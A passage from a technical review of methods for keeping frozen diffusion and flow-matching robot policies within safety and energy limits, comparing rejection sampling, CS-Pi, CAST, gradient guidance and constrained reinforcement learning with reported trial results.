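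A filter based on a control barrier function did much worse in the same study. It completed 43% of trials on the sorting task, compared with 80% for PACS. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving over the table, it completed 4% on average, compared with 69% for PACS under the same no-contact rule and 70% with no filter. The paths from the sorting task suggest that this happened because the barrier function kept pushing the arm away from the person into positions that the policy had not seen in training, and the policy often failed to recover.

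This seems to contradict *VLSA*, in which a barrier function raised task success, but the difference is probably due to the obstacles. A person's hand or a rolling ball soon moves away, so an arm that waits can carry on as planned. The milk cartons and wine bottles in *VLSA* stayed where they were, and the arm had to go around them. Cars, similarly, usually do better to brake than to swerve. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a filter for a diffusion-based driving planner, keeps the planned steering and corrects only the acceleration, so that avoiding one car does not push the vehicle into the next lane.

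Braking also requires a policy that still works when the arm slows down. Römer and colleagues left velocity out of the policy's inputs so that a slow or stationary arm would not produce unfamiliar ones. A frozen policy that does take velocity as an input may respond badly when the filter slows the arm. And PACS cannot steer the arm around a stationary obstacle, a problem Römer and colleagues leave to future work. If a wine glass stood in the path to the drawer, the arm would stop in front of it and stay there.

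## Is it better to choose among the policy's own samples than to edit them?

Choosing among the policy's samples is better than editing them when an edit would have to be large and the policy can produce a safe sample on its own. When a small detour is enough, editing a well-chosen sample works about as well. The main weakness of choosing is that safe samples may be rare or may run out partway through the task.

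An edited action can be safe and still useless, because the policy has to continue from wherever the edit leaves the robot. If no demonstration reached that state, the policy may never recover, as often happened with the barrier-function filter that Römer and colleagues tested. An unedited sample is a motion the policy might have made anyway, so it is more likely to lead to a state the demonstrations covered.

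### Drawing until something is safe

The simplest way to choose is rejection sampling, which draws action chunks from the policy until one satisfies the constraint, then executes it. The accepted chunk comes from exactly the distribution that constrained sampling aims for, which is the policy's own distribution restricted to chunks that satisfy the constraint. The method needs only a yes-or-no check of the constraint, not a gradient.

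The cost depends on β, the probability that a single sample is safe. All of N independent samples are unsafe with probability (1 − β)^N, so the chance of getting at least one safe sample is

p_N = 1 − (1 − β)^N

If 5% of the policy's reaches clear the glass and the robot draws eight, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples. The risk of having no safe sample also grows over an episode. If half the sampled chunks are safe (β = 0.5), a batch of eight has no safe chunk about once in 256 decisions, but the chance of at least one such batch in 40 decisions is 14%. A robot that chooses among the policy's samples therefore needs a fallback for when none is safe.

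*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) found that a good candidate is nearly always available when agents pick from named actions, such as picking up a sponge. Avoiding a new obstacle is harder because it can block the routes the policy usually samples. On the shelf task of Bhattacharya and colleagues, rejection sampling with up to 100 draws still collided in 39% of runs and used 36 times as many network calls as the unconstrained policy.

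Liu and colleagues object that choosing among samples wastes them when a constraint requires fine adjustments. If only one chunk in 1,000 fits through a narrow gap, a batch of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing one that fits. The gradient used to edit a chunk may at least point towards the gap.

An earlier comparison supports part of this objection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, steered frozen policies toward a path that a user had sketched through a simulated maze. When a policy's samples varied, choosing the one closest to the sketch worked without much loss of plausibility, but a policy that produced nearly the same path every time was hard to steer. A gradient method that repeats the guided denoising step several times at each noise level gave the best compromise between following the sketch and avoiding walls. However,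 the sketches expressed a user's wishes, and the policies had already been trained with those walls in place.

### Project, add noise and denoise again

CS-Pi, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, edits a sample only to decide where to draw the next one. It works with flow-matching policies, where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action):

1. Draw a chunk a from the frozen policy.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk a_safe, and let r be its distance from a.
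3. If r is practically zero, execute a.
4. Otherwise, set t = c/(c + r), where c is a constant that the engineer chooses, and mix the safe chunk with fresh noise ε: xₜ = t · a_safe + (1 − t) · ε.
5. Run the unmodified policy from time t to time 1 to get a new chunk, and return to step 2.
6. If no chunk is safe after a fixed number of rounds (five on the shelf), project the last one and execute the result.

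The larger the distance r that the projection moves the chunk, the less of the edit is kept. With c = 10, if the projection moved the chunk by 0.1 units, the policy restarts at t = 0.99 and the new chunk stays close to the safe one. If it moved the chunk by 10 units, the policy restarts at t = 0.5 and the new chunk can take a different route. The method approaches rejection sampling as c goes to zero and projection as c goes to infinity.

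In an idealized version of the loop, the next chunk comes from

q(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−‖a − a_safe‖² / (2σ²)), with σ = r/c

This is the policy's distribution weighted towards chunks near the safe one. The real sampler only approximates it, because the fresh noise shifts the centre of the weighting and the flow is deterministic. Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that the loop converges.

To test whether the loop can change routes, they used a policy with two clusters of actions, one completely blocked. Of 241 samples that started in the blocked cluster, CS-Pi moved 86% to the other one, close to the 93% for exact rejection sampling. Projection and SafeDiffuser moved none. Their outputs were all safe but lay beside the blocked cluster, where the policy would hardly ever act.

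The shelf task, in which a simulated arm fetches a cube past obstacles absent from training, is a more realistic test. Each method ran on 150 tasks, at the best settings that Bhattacharya and colleagues found for it:

| Sampler | Safe success | Reached the goal | Collided | Network calls per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
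| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% | 271 |

Projection and CS-Pi had similarly low collision rates, so CS-Pi leads almost entirely because it reaches the goal more often. Its 81.3% is somewhat high, since four further evaluations at the same value of c averaged 75.8%, still well above projection's single result. The count of network calls also excludes the time spent finding the nearest safe chunk. A run took 76 seconds of computing with CS-Pi, 49 with projection and 22 with gradient guidance.

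CS-Pi rarely needed a new route on the shelf. The average restart time was 0.994 in the first round, so the sampler added very little noise and each new chunk stayed near the projection. Here the method seems to work mainly because the policy repairs the edit, so CS-Pi is as much an editing method as a selection method.

SafeDiffuser's success on a simple test did not carry over to the shelf task. When steering past new obstacles in two dimensions, it had a safe success rate of 100%, against 99.8% for projection and 99.0% for CS-Pi, but on the shelf its rate was 13%. A correction in the two-dimensional task acts almost directly on the agent's position, while on the shelf it acts on seven joint angles, and a change that clears an obstacle may also move the gripper away from the cube. SafeDiffuser's guarantee also requires many small denoising steps, and a few of its shelf chunks diverged.

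When safe actions are scarce, CS-Pi depends more on its final projection. In a simulated task with 16 spheres around the arm, the loop ended without a safe chunk in 47% of tasks. Safe success was 92% with the final projection and 70% without it, compared with 62% for plain projection.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm, where π0.5 had to put an apple on a plate without hitting nearby objects. Over 20 trials per method, safe success was 55% for CS-Pi, 40% for projection, 25% for gradient guidance and 10% for the unguided policy. CS-Pi beat projection by three trials. Even its lead over gradient guidance could be luck, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

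In those trials, the first sample was already safe for 74% of chunks, and the loop found a safe one for another 21%, so the robot executed an unedited policy output about 95% of the time. The final projection supplied the remaining chunks and was needed at least once in 15 of the 20 trials. Half of the projected chunks still overlapped an obstacle by about a centimetre or more.

The same loop handles a soft preference if step 2 looks for a nearby chunk with a lower cost instead of the nearest safe one. When the task was to reach a point with the gripper facing down, CS-Pi succeeded in 66% of runs, compared with 7% for the best gradient guidance. An engineer can also apply a preference first and the safety projection second, so that safety takes priority. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) also ranks costs by priority, but combines gradient steering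 with a choice among candidates.

### Check eight chunks, then rank the safe ones

CS-Pi has no estimate of which safe chunk will best complete the task. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, add one. Their method, CAST, makes each decision as follows:

1. Draw eight chunks from the frozen policy in one batch.
2. Discard those that fail a safety check.
3. Score the rest with a critic, the average of five small networks that predict task success.
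4. Execute the chunk with the highest score, without changing it.
5. If no chunk passes, fall back on an output filter or a braking manoeuvre.

The critic is trained on runs of the frozen policy (2,000 for the main manipulation task). It does not need information about the constraint, so it can be reused for a new obstacle.

The safety check predicts where the robot and the obstacle will be at each step j of the chunk. A chunk passes if, at every step,

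b(p̂ⱼ, ξ̂ⱼ) ≥ e + qⱼ + (1 − κ)ʲ · b₀

Here b is the barrier function and b₀ is its current value. p̂ⱼ and ξ̂ⱼ are the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle, and e and qⱼ are the respective margins for error in those predictions. The last term is the barrier condition, which limits the speed of approach. Moroncelli and Roveda switched this term off (κ = 1) for their main moving-obstacle test, so the check in that test only required enough predicted clearance during the chunk's four commands.

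The paper's safety theorem guarantees that the constraint holds at every step of every chunk that passed the check, provided the robot stays within e of its predicted position and the obstacle stays within qⱼ of its own. The distance between them can then be at most e + qⱼ shorter than predicted, and the check already reserves that margin. The guarantee holds however bad the critic is, because the critic receives only chunks that have passed.

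The obstacle margins can come from data. Record how the obstacle moves in, say, 99 episodes, and note the largest forecast error in each, scaled so that errors at different look-ahead times are comparable. A margin equal to the 95th smallest of these values will cover an entire new episode with a probability of at least 95%. The chance of any violation in an episode is then at most

ε + P(the robot's own prediction error uses up the remaining room)

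with ε = 5% in this example. The new episode must resemble the recorded ones, and the obstacle must not react to the robot, which excludes a person who steps aside for it. In a simulated check with a 5% target, forecasts left their margins in 4.5% of CAST's episodes, and collisions occurred in at most 0.5%.

A second theorem concerns how far CAST departs from the policy. Let ρ be the distribution of the chunk it executes when at least one sample passes. Then

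log(1/β) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) ≤ log(1/β) + log N

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term log(1/β) is the price of safety itself, which no method that executes only safe chunks can avoid. Ranking adds at most log N. In plainer terms, no chunk becomes more than N times as likely as it would be under the policy restricted to safe chunks. With β = 0.05 and N = 8, the factor is at most 1.19, because a batch seldom contains two safe chunks for the critic to choose between.

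Projecting a chunk onto the boundary of the safe set often puts it on a surface that the policy hits with probability zero, which makes the divergence from the policy infinite. An infinite divergence need not matter in practice, since moving a chunk by a hundredth of a millimetre can also cause one. The edit is a problem if it leads to a state from which the policy cannot continue.

The main tests use a simulated arm that has to pick up and deliver a can. The table gives safe success over 200 episodes for each kind of obstacle:

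| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Ceiling and wall | Pillar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen policy | 34% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Output filter | 61% | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| Projection during denoising | 60% | 51% | 45% | 52% |
| First safe sample, no critic | 60% | 53% | 47% | 49% |
| Critic's favourite, then filter | 89% | 81% | 72% | 86% |
| CAST | 89% | 85% | 79% | 86% |

CAST beats the output filter by 28 to 36 percentage points, but according to the table, little of that gain comes from selection itself. Executing the first safe sample works no better than filtering. The gain comes mainly from the critic, which helps even without an obstacle. In that case, executing the sample it scores highest out of eight raises task success from 56% to 91%. A filter that edits the critic's highest-scoring sample gets most or all of the same gain. On six new obstacle set-ups, that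 combination and CAST both averaged 88%.

When an obstacle needs only a small detour, having a good critic matters much more than whether the robot selects or edits samples. That choice matters more when the edit has to be large, as it does under a tight limit on motor effort.

A critic can also help on a real robot. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 481,000 weights on π0.5's own runs to predict success, then used it to choose between two chunks at each decision. On three real tasks, average success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. In simulation it rose less, from 78.8% to 82.3%, and choosing between the two chunks at random gave 77.5%. The network added about 5% to the time per decision. It learned to predict only task success, so without a separate safety check it could favour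 a chunk that opens the drawer but knocks over the glass.

### Safe now, stuck later

A safe chunk can lead to a dead end, a state from which the policy produces either no safe chunks or only ones that brake. Suppose the arm can pass the glass on the left or the right, but a vase blocks the left route farther on. The first half-second of a leftward reach touches nothing, so it passes the check. By the time the next chunk can reach the vase, every sample continues to the left, so none is safe.

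Moroncelli and Roveda studied this with a simulated wheeled robot that had learned to pass an obstacle on either side. When a forbidden zone blocked one route, the robot never entered the zone with either the output filter or CAST, but it stalled in 20% of runs with the filter and 15% with CAST.

Their remedy is to use a model to simulate several futures for each safe candidate. In each future, the robot keeps drawing small batches from the policy and executing the first safe chunk. The candidate's estimated "viability" is the share of these futures in which the robot finds a safe chunk at each of the next L decisions or reaches the goal first. The controller executes the candidate with the highest critic score among those with a viability of at least 0.5, or the most viable candidate if none reaches 0.5.

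They also trained a network to predict viability from 3,000 logged episodes per policy, so that the robot need not simulate any futures. Each logged chunk gets the label 1 if the next L decisions all had a safe sample and nothing failed. The table compares both versions on the wheeled robot and on a simulated quadrotor with no-fly zones, with 500 new zones for each of three policies:

| Controller | Wheeled robot, safe success | Quadrotor, safe success |
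| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | 72% | 44% |
| Critic's favourite, then filter | 86% | 69% |
| CAST without look-ahead | 81% | 68% |
| CAST with simulated look-ahead | 99% | 93% |
| CAST with learned look-ahead | 95% | 98% |

An edit can satisfy the safety constraint and still ruin the task. The filter kept the quadrotor out of every no-fly zone, but the altered thrust commands made it crash in 56% of runs.

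Look-ahead has to reach past the point where the robot commits to a route. On the wheeled robot, looking one, two or four decisions ahead gave 80% to 83%, about the same as no look-ahead. Looking eight decisions ahead, or 3.2 seconds, gave 99%. The number of simulated futures mattered far less. Simulating one future per candidate gave 98%, because nearly every candidate was either clearly viable or clearly a dead end.

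Training the critic on examples that include forbidden zones also helps avoid dead ends. With this training, CAST reached 98% on the wheeled robot and 100% on the quadrotor, and editing the sample the critic scored highest did equally well. Some dead ends therefore come from the critic rather than from editing, since a critic that doesn't account for the zone can send the robot down the blocked route with or without a filter afterwards.

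Simulated look-ahead takes a lot of computation. It can require more than 1,000 policy samples per decision on the wheeled robot and 2,000 on the quadrotor. It raised the time per decision from 1.7 to 18 milliseconds on the wheeled robot and from 2.8 to 136 milliseconds on the quadrotor, even though these policies are small networks. A policy with billions of weights could hardly generate so many extra samples in time, and a camera-based policy would also need simulated images of each future. For the can task, the look-ahead ran on a copy of the simulator, which a real robot does not have. With a pillar in the way, it lowered safe success on that task from 88% to 77%, because CAST's own choices were already viable and keeping options open slowed the arm's progress.

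### What more samples can and cannot do

Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a safe one, but it also gives the critic more chances to be wrong. These are the can-task results with a moving obstacle, again over 200 episodes:

| Samples per decision | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAST, safe success | 56% | 87% | 89% | 87% | 80% | 77% |

Choosing between two samples gives almost all of the gain, and choosing among 32 loses part of it. A larger batch is more likely to contain a chunk that the critic badly overrates, and the critic is then likely to pick that chunk. If the critic badly overrates one safe chunk in 100 and all the samples are safe, a batch of eight contains such a chunk 8% of the time and a batch of 32 contains one 28% of the time. Moroncelli and Roveda's bound on how much ranking can lose includes a term of this form, 1 −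 (1 − η)^N, where η is the share of badly scored chunks and N is the number of samples.

Even a critic that predicts its target perfectly can choose badly if that target leaves out the constraint. Suppose the policy takes each of two routes half the time, and a critic that doesn't account for the forbidden zone scores the blocked route slightly higher. With one sample, the robot takes the open route half the time, but with eight it does so only if all eight samples follow that route, which has a probability of 0.4%. This seems to be what happened to the wheeled robot, whose rate of safe success without look-ahead fell from 81% with eight samples to 37% with 256 and 14% with 1,024.

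With the best possible rule for choosing, more samples can only help, but there is a ceiling. Let W_ℓ(s) be the highest probability, starting from state s, of finding a safe sample at each of the next ℓ decisions by selection alone. It satisfies

W₀(s) = 1, W_ℓ(s) = E[max W_{ℓ−1}(f(s, aᵢ))]

where the maximum runs over the safe samples in a batch (and is zero if there are none), and f gives the state that a chunk leads to. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that as N grows, this probability approaches either 1 or 0. It approaches 1 only if the policy gives some probability to safe chunks from which it can carry on in the same way. If the policy never reaches around the right side of the glass, a million samples will not contain such a reach. An edit can produce one, though the policy may not know how to finish it.

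Real policies can come close to this limit. When a pillar stood where another simulated arm had to insert a part, 56% of batches contained no safe chunk, and replacing the critic's scores with random ones worked about as well. With a camera-based policy on the can task and a large obstacle, CAST had a safe success rate of 36%, compared with 33% for the output filter and 41% for filtering the chunk the critic scored highest.

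A filter could also account for the variety in the policy's outputs instead of correcting a single sample. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) computes the safe trajectory that departs least, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a mixture of possible manoeuvres. In principle, it can switch to another manoeuvre when the first is blocked. However, it needs an explicit description of the mixture, and a diffusion policy provides only samples.

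Braking is often a better fallback than editing when a batch contains nothing safe. In a test where a pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's path, CAST originally fell back on a filter's correction, even if the corrected chunk failed the safety check. Moroncelli and Roveda replaced this with the braking manoeuvre already checked along with the last safe chunk. Safe success rose from 60% to 81%. Contacts also rose, from 0.7% to 1.3% of runs, but in every case the robot had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

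## Can a frozen policy be held to an energy budget?

A frozen policy can be held to a budget on command effort, a rough stand-in for energy that can be calculated from the commands before the robot moves. The evidence on battery energy is weaker. Gradient guidance has cut a walking robot's battery use by 20%, but that method doesn't set a limit on battery use.

### Mechanical energy, battery energy and effort

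A motor that applies a torque τ while its joint turns at a velocity q̇ delivers τ · q̇ watts of mechanical power. The usual measure of mechanical energy adds up the size of this power over all joints j and time steps t:

E = Σₜ Σⱼ |τⱼ,ₜ · q̇ⱼ,ₜ| · Δt

Here Δt is the length of a time step. A torque of 10 newton-metres at 5 radians per second delivers 50 watts, or 1 joule over a step of 0.02 seconds.

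The energy the battery has to supply differs from E. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured the electrical power of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and modelled it as the sum of three parts: a constant idle power, heat in the motors that grows with the square of the torque, and net mechanical power. A Go2 standing still under a load does no mechanical work, but its motors still heat up and drain the battery. When the robot brakes, the formula for E counts the braking power as consumption, whereas in their model it flows back to the supply.

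The choice of measure affects how much energy a robot saves. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (Nai, You and colleagues, 2025) retrained a walking policy to use less power. Penalising a formula for mechanical power plus motor heat reduced net battery power by 5 to 12%, depending on speed. Penalising the output of a network trained to predict the measured battery current from torques and joint velocities reduced it by 24 to 28%.

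Keeping total energy use low does not protect the motors either, because heat builds up in a few of them. A Go2 carrying 5 kilograms on its back and walking at 1 metre per second under a learned policy overheated and shut down after 19 minutes, long before its battery was empty.

Command effort is a cruder measure than either kind of energy. It captures the size of the commands, for example as their average square, but doesn't measure how much energy the motors draw.

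### Why a budget differs from an obstacle

A single movement can hit a wine glass, but it usually takes many actions to exceed an energy budget. Whether an action is acceptable therefore depends on how much energy the robot has already used. Jerking the drawer with 30 joules is fine at the start of an episode with a 100-joule budget, but not when 20 joules remain. Using less energy early also leaves more for later, whereas keeping well clear of a glass now doesn't make it acceptable to touch it later.

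*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the remaining budget as part of the robot's state. It proves that, in a deterministic environment, a controller meets a cumulative limit exactly when it tracks the remaining budget and takes only "persistently safe" actions. Roughly, an action is persistently safe if it leaves enough budget to cover the least energy needed to continue. If opening the drawer takes at least 40 more joules, an action that leaves 35 makes it impossible to finish within budget, even though only 65 of the 100 joules have been used. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of the least energy needed to finish from any state, which is much harder to get than the distance to a glass.

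### Guiding a walking robot towards lower energy use

*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) used gradient guidance to save energy on a Go2. Its planner, Diffusion-MPC, plans 11 control steps (0.22 seconds) ahead, executes part of the plan and then plans again. Like Diffuser, it denoises predicted states and actions together.

The predicted states include joint velocities but not torques, so Huang and colleagues trained a second network to predict a plan's mechanical energy, as defined by the formula above. The planner starts one or more candidate plans from different noise. At every denoising step, it uses the gradient of the predicted energy to guide each plan towards lower energy. If there is a hard limit, such as a permitted range for a joint, it also projects each plan onto that limit. It then executes the candidate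 with the lowest predicted energy.

They tested the planner on 1,000 simulated robots for 3,000 steps, or one minute of walking. The robots had to follow speed commands almost as well as without planning, so they could not save energy simply by slowing down. The table gives the average energy penalty, which Huang and colleagues rescaled, so it has no unit:

| Candidates | Without guidance | With guidance |
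| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.519 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 0.626 | 0.482 |

An ordinary diffusion policy had an energy penalty of 0.774. Guiding a single plan lowered the penalty by 37%, while choosing the best of 100 unguided plans lowered it by 24%. Choosing the best of 100 guided plans lowered it by only another 7%. Selection helped much less here than on the obstacle tasks above, probably because saving energy rarely requires a different route. Many small changes to a gait each save a little energy, and gradient guidance can make them all at once. Projection without guidance gave a penalty of 0.700, but Huang and colleagues do not define an energy constraint to project onto, so it is unclear what limit the projection imposed.

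In the test on the real robot, the battery started half charged, the commanded speed was 0.6 metres per second, and the charge was recorded every 10 metres. Guidance reduced battery use by 20%. With guidance, the robot also moved more smoothly and lifted its feet less.

The saving on a real robot would probably be smaller than in simulation, because guidance cannot reduce idle power. Nai and colleagues report both net and gross savings. If "net" means after subtracting idle power, their figures imply that idle power made up about 20 to 30% of their robot's draw. With an idle share of 30%, a 20% battery saving would mean walking power fell by about 29%. Huang and colleagues could perhaps save more by replacing the mechanical measure with a model of battery current, but guidance might then exploit that model's errors. Nai and colleagues recognised this risk in their own training and penalised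 large departures from the policy that collected the data.

Diffusion-MPC lowers energy consumption but enforces no limit on it. The sampler keeps no running total of energy used, and the energy network covers only the next 0.22 seconds. A robot that uses 20% less energy per metre but walks 25% farther drains the battery just as much as before.

Before freezing the planner, Huang and colleagues also trained it on its own runs, not just on demonstrations. They first trained it on 4,000 trajectories from another controller. They then ran it in a simulator with varied friction, mass and motor strength, kept the runs with the highest returns, and trained it further on those, giving the best ones the most weight. They added the energy guidance after freezing it.

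This fine-tuning made a large difference to whether the robot could walk at all:

| Commanded speed | Simulation, fine-tuned | Simulation, not fine-tuned | Real robot, fine-tuned | Real robot, not fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s | 99.7% | 46.6% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.7 m/s | 90.5% | 23.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 98.8% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% |

The figures are the percentages of 10-metre runs on the real robot that succeeded. The 20% saving is therefore evidence about guiding a planner that already walks reliably. A downloaded policy trained only on demonstrations may not be that reliable.

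### Adding a running total to guidance

Gradient guidance can take a budget into account if the controller keeps a running total. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) does this with TREBI, a method built on Diffuser. At each denoising step, guidance uses the gradient of the reward. If the plan's predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, guidance also subtracts n times the gradient of the cost. After each action, the controller deducts the actual cost from the budget and plans again.

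In the drawer example, guidance would not push a plan predicted to use 60 joules towards saving energy if 70 joules remained, but it would if only 50 remained. The engineer can change the budget at any time without retraining the planner.

Lin and colleagues prove that under TREBI's ideal target distribution, the probability of exceeding the budget goes to zero as n grows, but the sampler does not reach that distribution. On a simulated pendulum, raising n helped at first, but at n = 10,000 both reward and compliance got worse because such a large penalty makes the guidance too abrupt. In a ten-day test on an advertising platform, where the constraint was a minimum return on spending, TREBI violated the constraint in 14.7% of cases, compared with 18.7 to 22.9% for the other four methods.

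A later comparison was less favourable to TREBI, whose average cumulative safety cost stayed within a tight limit on only 15 of 38 simulated tasks (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*). In the same study, the costs that classifiers predicted during denoising correlated weakly with the true totals. A sampler that relies on such predictions may start saving too late or save unnecessarily.

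The same paper's planner, SDGD, met the limit on 36 tasks. Its denoising network takes the cost limit as an input, and it uses a gradient only for the reward. With the two roles swapped, so that the gradient controlled cost, the planner exceeded the limit on all five tasks tested, by between 11% and more than 800%. The swapped version differs from TREBI in other ways, but the results of both suggest that gradients of a learned cost are poorly suited to strict budgets.

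SDGD is not a solution for a frozen policy, though, because Chen and colleagues trained its network on trajectories labelled with their total cost. The network can accept a new limit on that cost, even mid-episode, but limiting a different quantity would require new labels and retraining. The scores are also averages over episodes, so single runs may still exceed the limit. SDGD made 2.1 decisions per second and TREBI 1.1 on a high-end graphics card, while the Go2 needs a new plan about six times a second.

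### Checking each chunk against the running budget

CAST, the method of Moroncelli and Roveda that has a critic choose among the policy's safe samples, enforces a budget by arithmetic. Let Sₖ be the effort of the first k chunks, c(a) the effort of a candidate chunk a, and b the permitted average effort per chunk (not a barrier function, as in earlier formulas). The candidate passes if

Sₖ + c(a) ≤ b(k + 1)

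Suppose b = 0.30 and the first three chunks use 0.80 in total, 0.10 less than permitted. The total after the fourth chunk may be at most 1.20, so that chunk may use up to 0.40. The fifth chunk may then use up to 0.30 if the fourth used the full 0.40, or up to 0.60 if the fourth used only 0.10.

As long as every chunk passes, the total effort never exceeds bk after k chunks, so the allowance for the next chunk is always at least b. When no sample fits the allowance, the controller can scale down a chunk's commands until the chunk fits. If effort is the average squared command, a chunk with an effort of 0.60 fits an allowance of 0.40 once the controller multiplies every command by √(0.40/0.60), about 0.82. The budget therefore holds in every episode, however poor the critic is.

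The rule is stricter than a budget for the whole episode because the robot can carry unused allowance forward but can't use later allowance early. With b = 0.30, the first chunk can't use 0.50, even if the drawer sticks only at the start and the rest of the task needs almost no effort. The rule is also looser in one way, because the allowance grows with every decision, so a slow robot may use more in total than a fast one. To cap the total, the engineer must also cap the number of decisions.

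Carrying unused energy forward seems to help. At b = 0.25, a simulated arm succeeded in delivering a can in 46% of episodes when a filter scaled down its chunks only as much as needed to keep the running average within b. The arm succeeded in 37% when the filter capped every chunk at b, regardless of how much energy earlier chunks had saved.

The next table shows how often each robot completed its task within the energy budget. The controllers that choose among samples drew eight per decision. Each row covers 200 episodes for the arm, 1,500 for the quadrotor and 900 for the humanoid, all in simulation.

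| Robot and budget b | Scale the policy's chunk | First chunk that fits | Critic's favourite, then scale | CAST | CAST with look-ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, 0.20 | 34% | 31% | 30% | 64% | 43% |
| Arm, 0.30 | 50% | 43% | 61% | 72% | 69% |
| Quadrotor, 1.01 | 17% | 2% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadrotor, 1.015 | 58% | 62% | 71% | 83% | 89% |
| Quadrotor, 1.03 | 58% | 72% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
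| Humanoid, 0.52 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 9% | 51% |
| Humanoid, 0.55 | 2% | 3% | 60% | 57% | 86% |
| Humanoid, 0.65 | 48% | 51% | 88% | 88% | 89% |

On the arm, picking chunks for low effort alone does not help. Executing the first chunk that fits the budget did slightly worse than scaling, and at b = 0.25 its success rate fell from 46% with one sample to 29% with 32. The chunks that fit are probably those in which the arm hardly moves, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one. CAST avoids this problem because its critic scores chunks higher when they advance the task.

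Whether it is better to check the budget before or after ranking depends on the number of samples. With eight samples at b = 0.25, CAST succeeded in 71% of episodes, against 43% for scaling the critic's top-ranked sample. With two samples, CAST succeeded in 66% and scaling in 70%. On a second arm task, placing a nut on a peg, the budgets required less scaling, and scaling the top-ranked sample did slightly better than CAST even with eight samples.

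For the quadrotor, effort is the square of the thrust-to-weight ratio, so steady hovering takes an effort of exactly 1. A budget of 1.01 leaves almost nothing for manoeuvring, and hardly any of the policy's chunks stay within it. At that budget, CAST never completed the task, while scaling the policy's own chunks succeeded in 17% of episodes. The few chunks within the budget may be ones in which the quadrotor sinks. At a budget of 1.015, CAST did much better than scaling, which reduced the thrust and made the quadrotor lose height.

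Scaling is worst for the humanoid, because its balance depends on the torques that the filter reduces. Averaged over four budgets from 0.55 to 0.65, the humanoid fell in 74% of episodes with the filter. The budget caused only part of this, since the policy succeeded in only 49% of episodes without a budget. Choosing the sample that the critic scored highest out of eight raised success without a budget to 88%, so much of CAST's lead over the filter comes from the critic. At tight budgets, looking 0.3 seconds ahead made the biggest difference, because a low-effort action can satisfy the budget now but leave the humanoid in a position from which it falls.

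None of these tests measured energy. The arm's effort is the average of its squared position commands, and the humanoid's is the average of its squared normalised motor commands. The quadrotor's limit, which Moroncelli and Roveda call an energy budget, is also calculated from commands.

The same check could work with battery energy if Sₖ came from a power meter and a model predicted c(a). Prediction errors would not build up, because the meter would correct the total after every chunk. If the model never underestimated a chunk by more than 2 joules, and every executed chunk passed the check, the total would never exceed the running limit by more than 2 joules.

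However, shrinking a chunk would no longer always bring it within the budget. That argument holds only if zero commands use no energy, but a Go2 draws power even when idle, and more when it holds up its own weight. If b is smaller than the energy the robot needs to stand for the duration of a chunk, the robot will eventually exceed the budget even if it stands still.

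## When is it better to train the constraint into the policy?

Training is the better choice when the engineer knows the constraint in advance, expects it to stay the same, and cannot easily check it while the robot runs. One example is a permanent cap on a humanoid's walking power. Training is a poor way to protect a wine glass that someone has just put down, because the glass may be gone before training finishes. Training also gives weaker assurance than a filter or a safety check, because a trained policy may satisfy its limit on average, but no module checks the next action.

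### From a fixed penalty to a stated limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The usual way to make it save energy is to train it on r − w·c, where r is the task reward, c is a cost such as motor power, and w is a fixed weight. Because w has no physical meaning, an engineer who wants the robot to open the drawer with 100 joules cannot calculate the right w, and has to guess a value, train, measure the result and try again.

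Constrained training starts from the limit d instead:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected cost. The algorithm trains on r − λc, and after each batch of runs it updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĵ_c − d))

Ĵ_c is the average cost measured in the batch, and η is a step size. With a limit of 100 joules, a batch average of 130 joules and η = 0.001, λ rises by 0.03, so energy counts for more in the next policy update. Once the average drops below 100, λ decreases.

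The primal-dual sampler described earlier uses the same rule but updates λ at every denoising step instead of after every batch of training runs. Both methods limit only an average, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

### Power limits for underwater vehicles and a humanoid

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) compared three policies on simulated underwater vehicles. The first was trained only on the task reward. The second was also trained on a fixed-weight bonus, which was larger for smaller commands. The third used constrained training with a limit on average thruster power, calculated from the thrust. Each vehicle had to hold a position and follow three differently shaped paths. The table shows power and success averaged over these four tasks.

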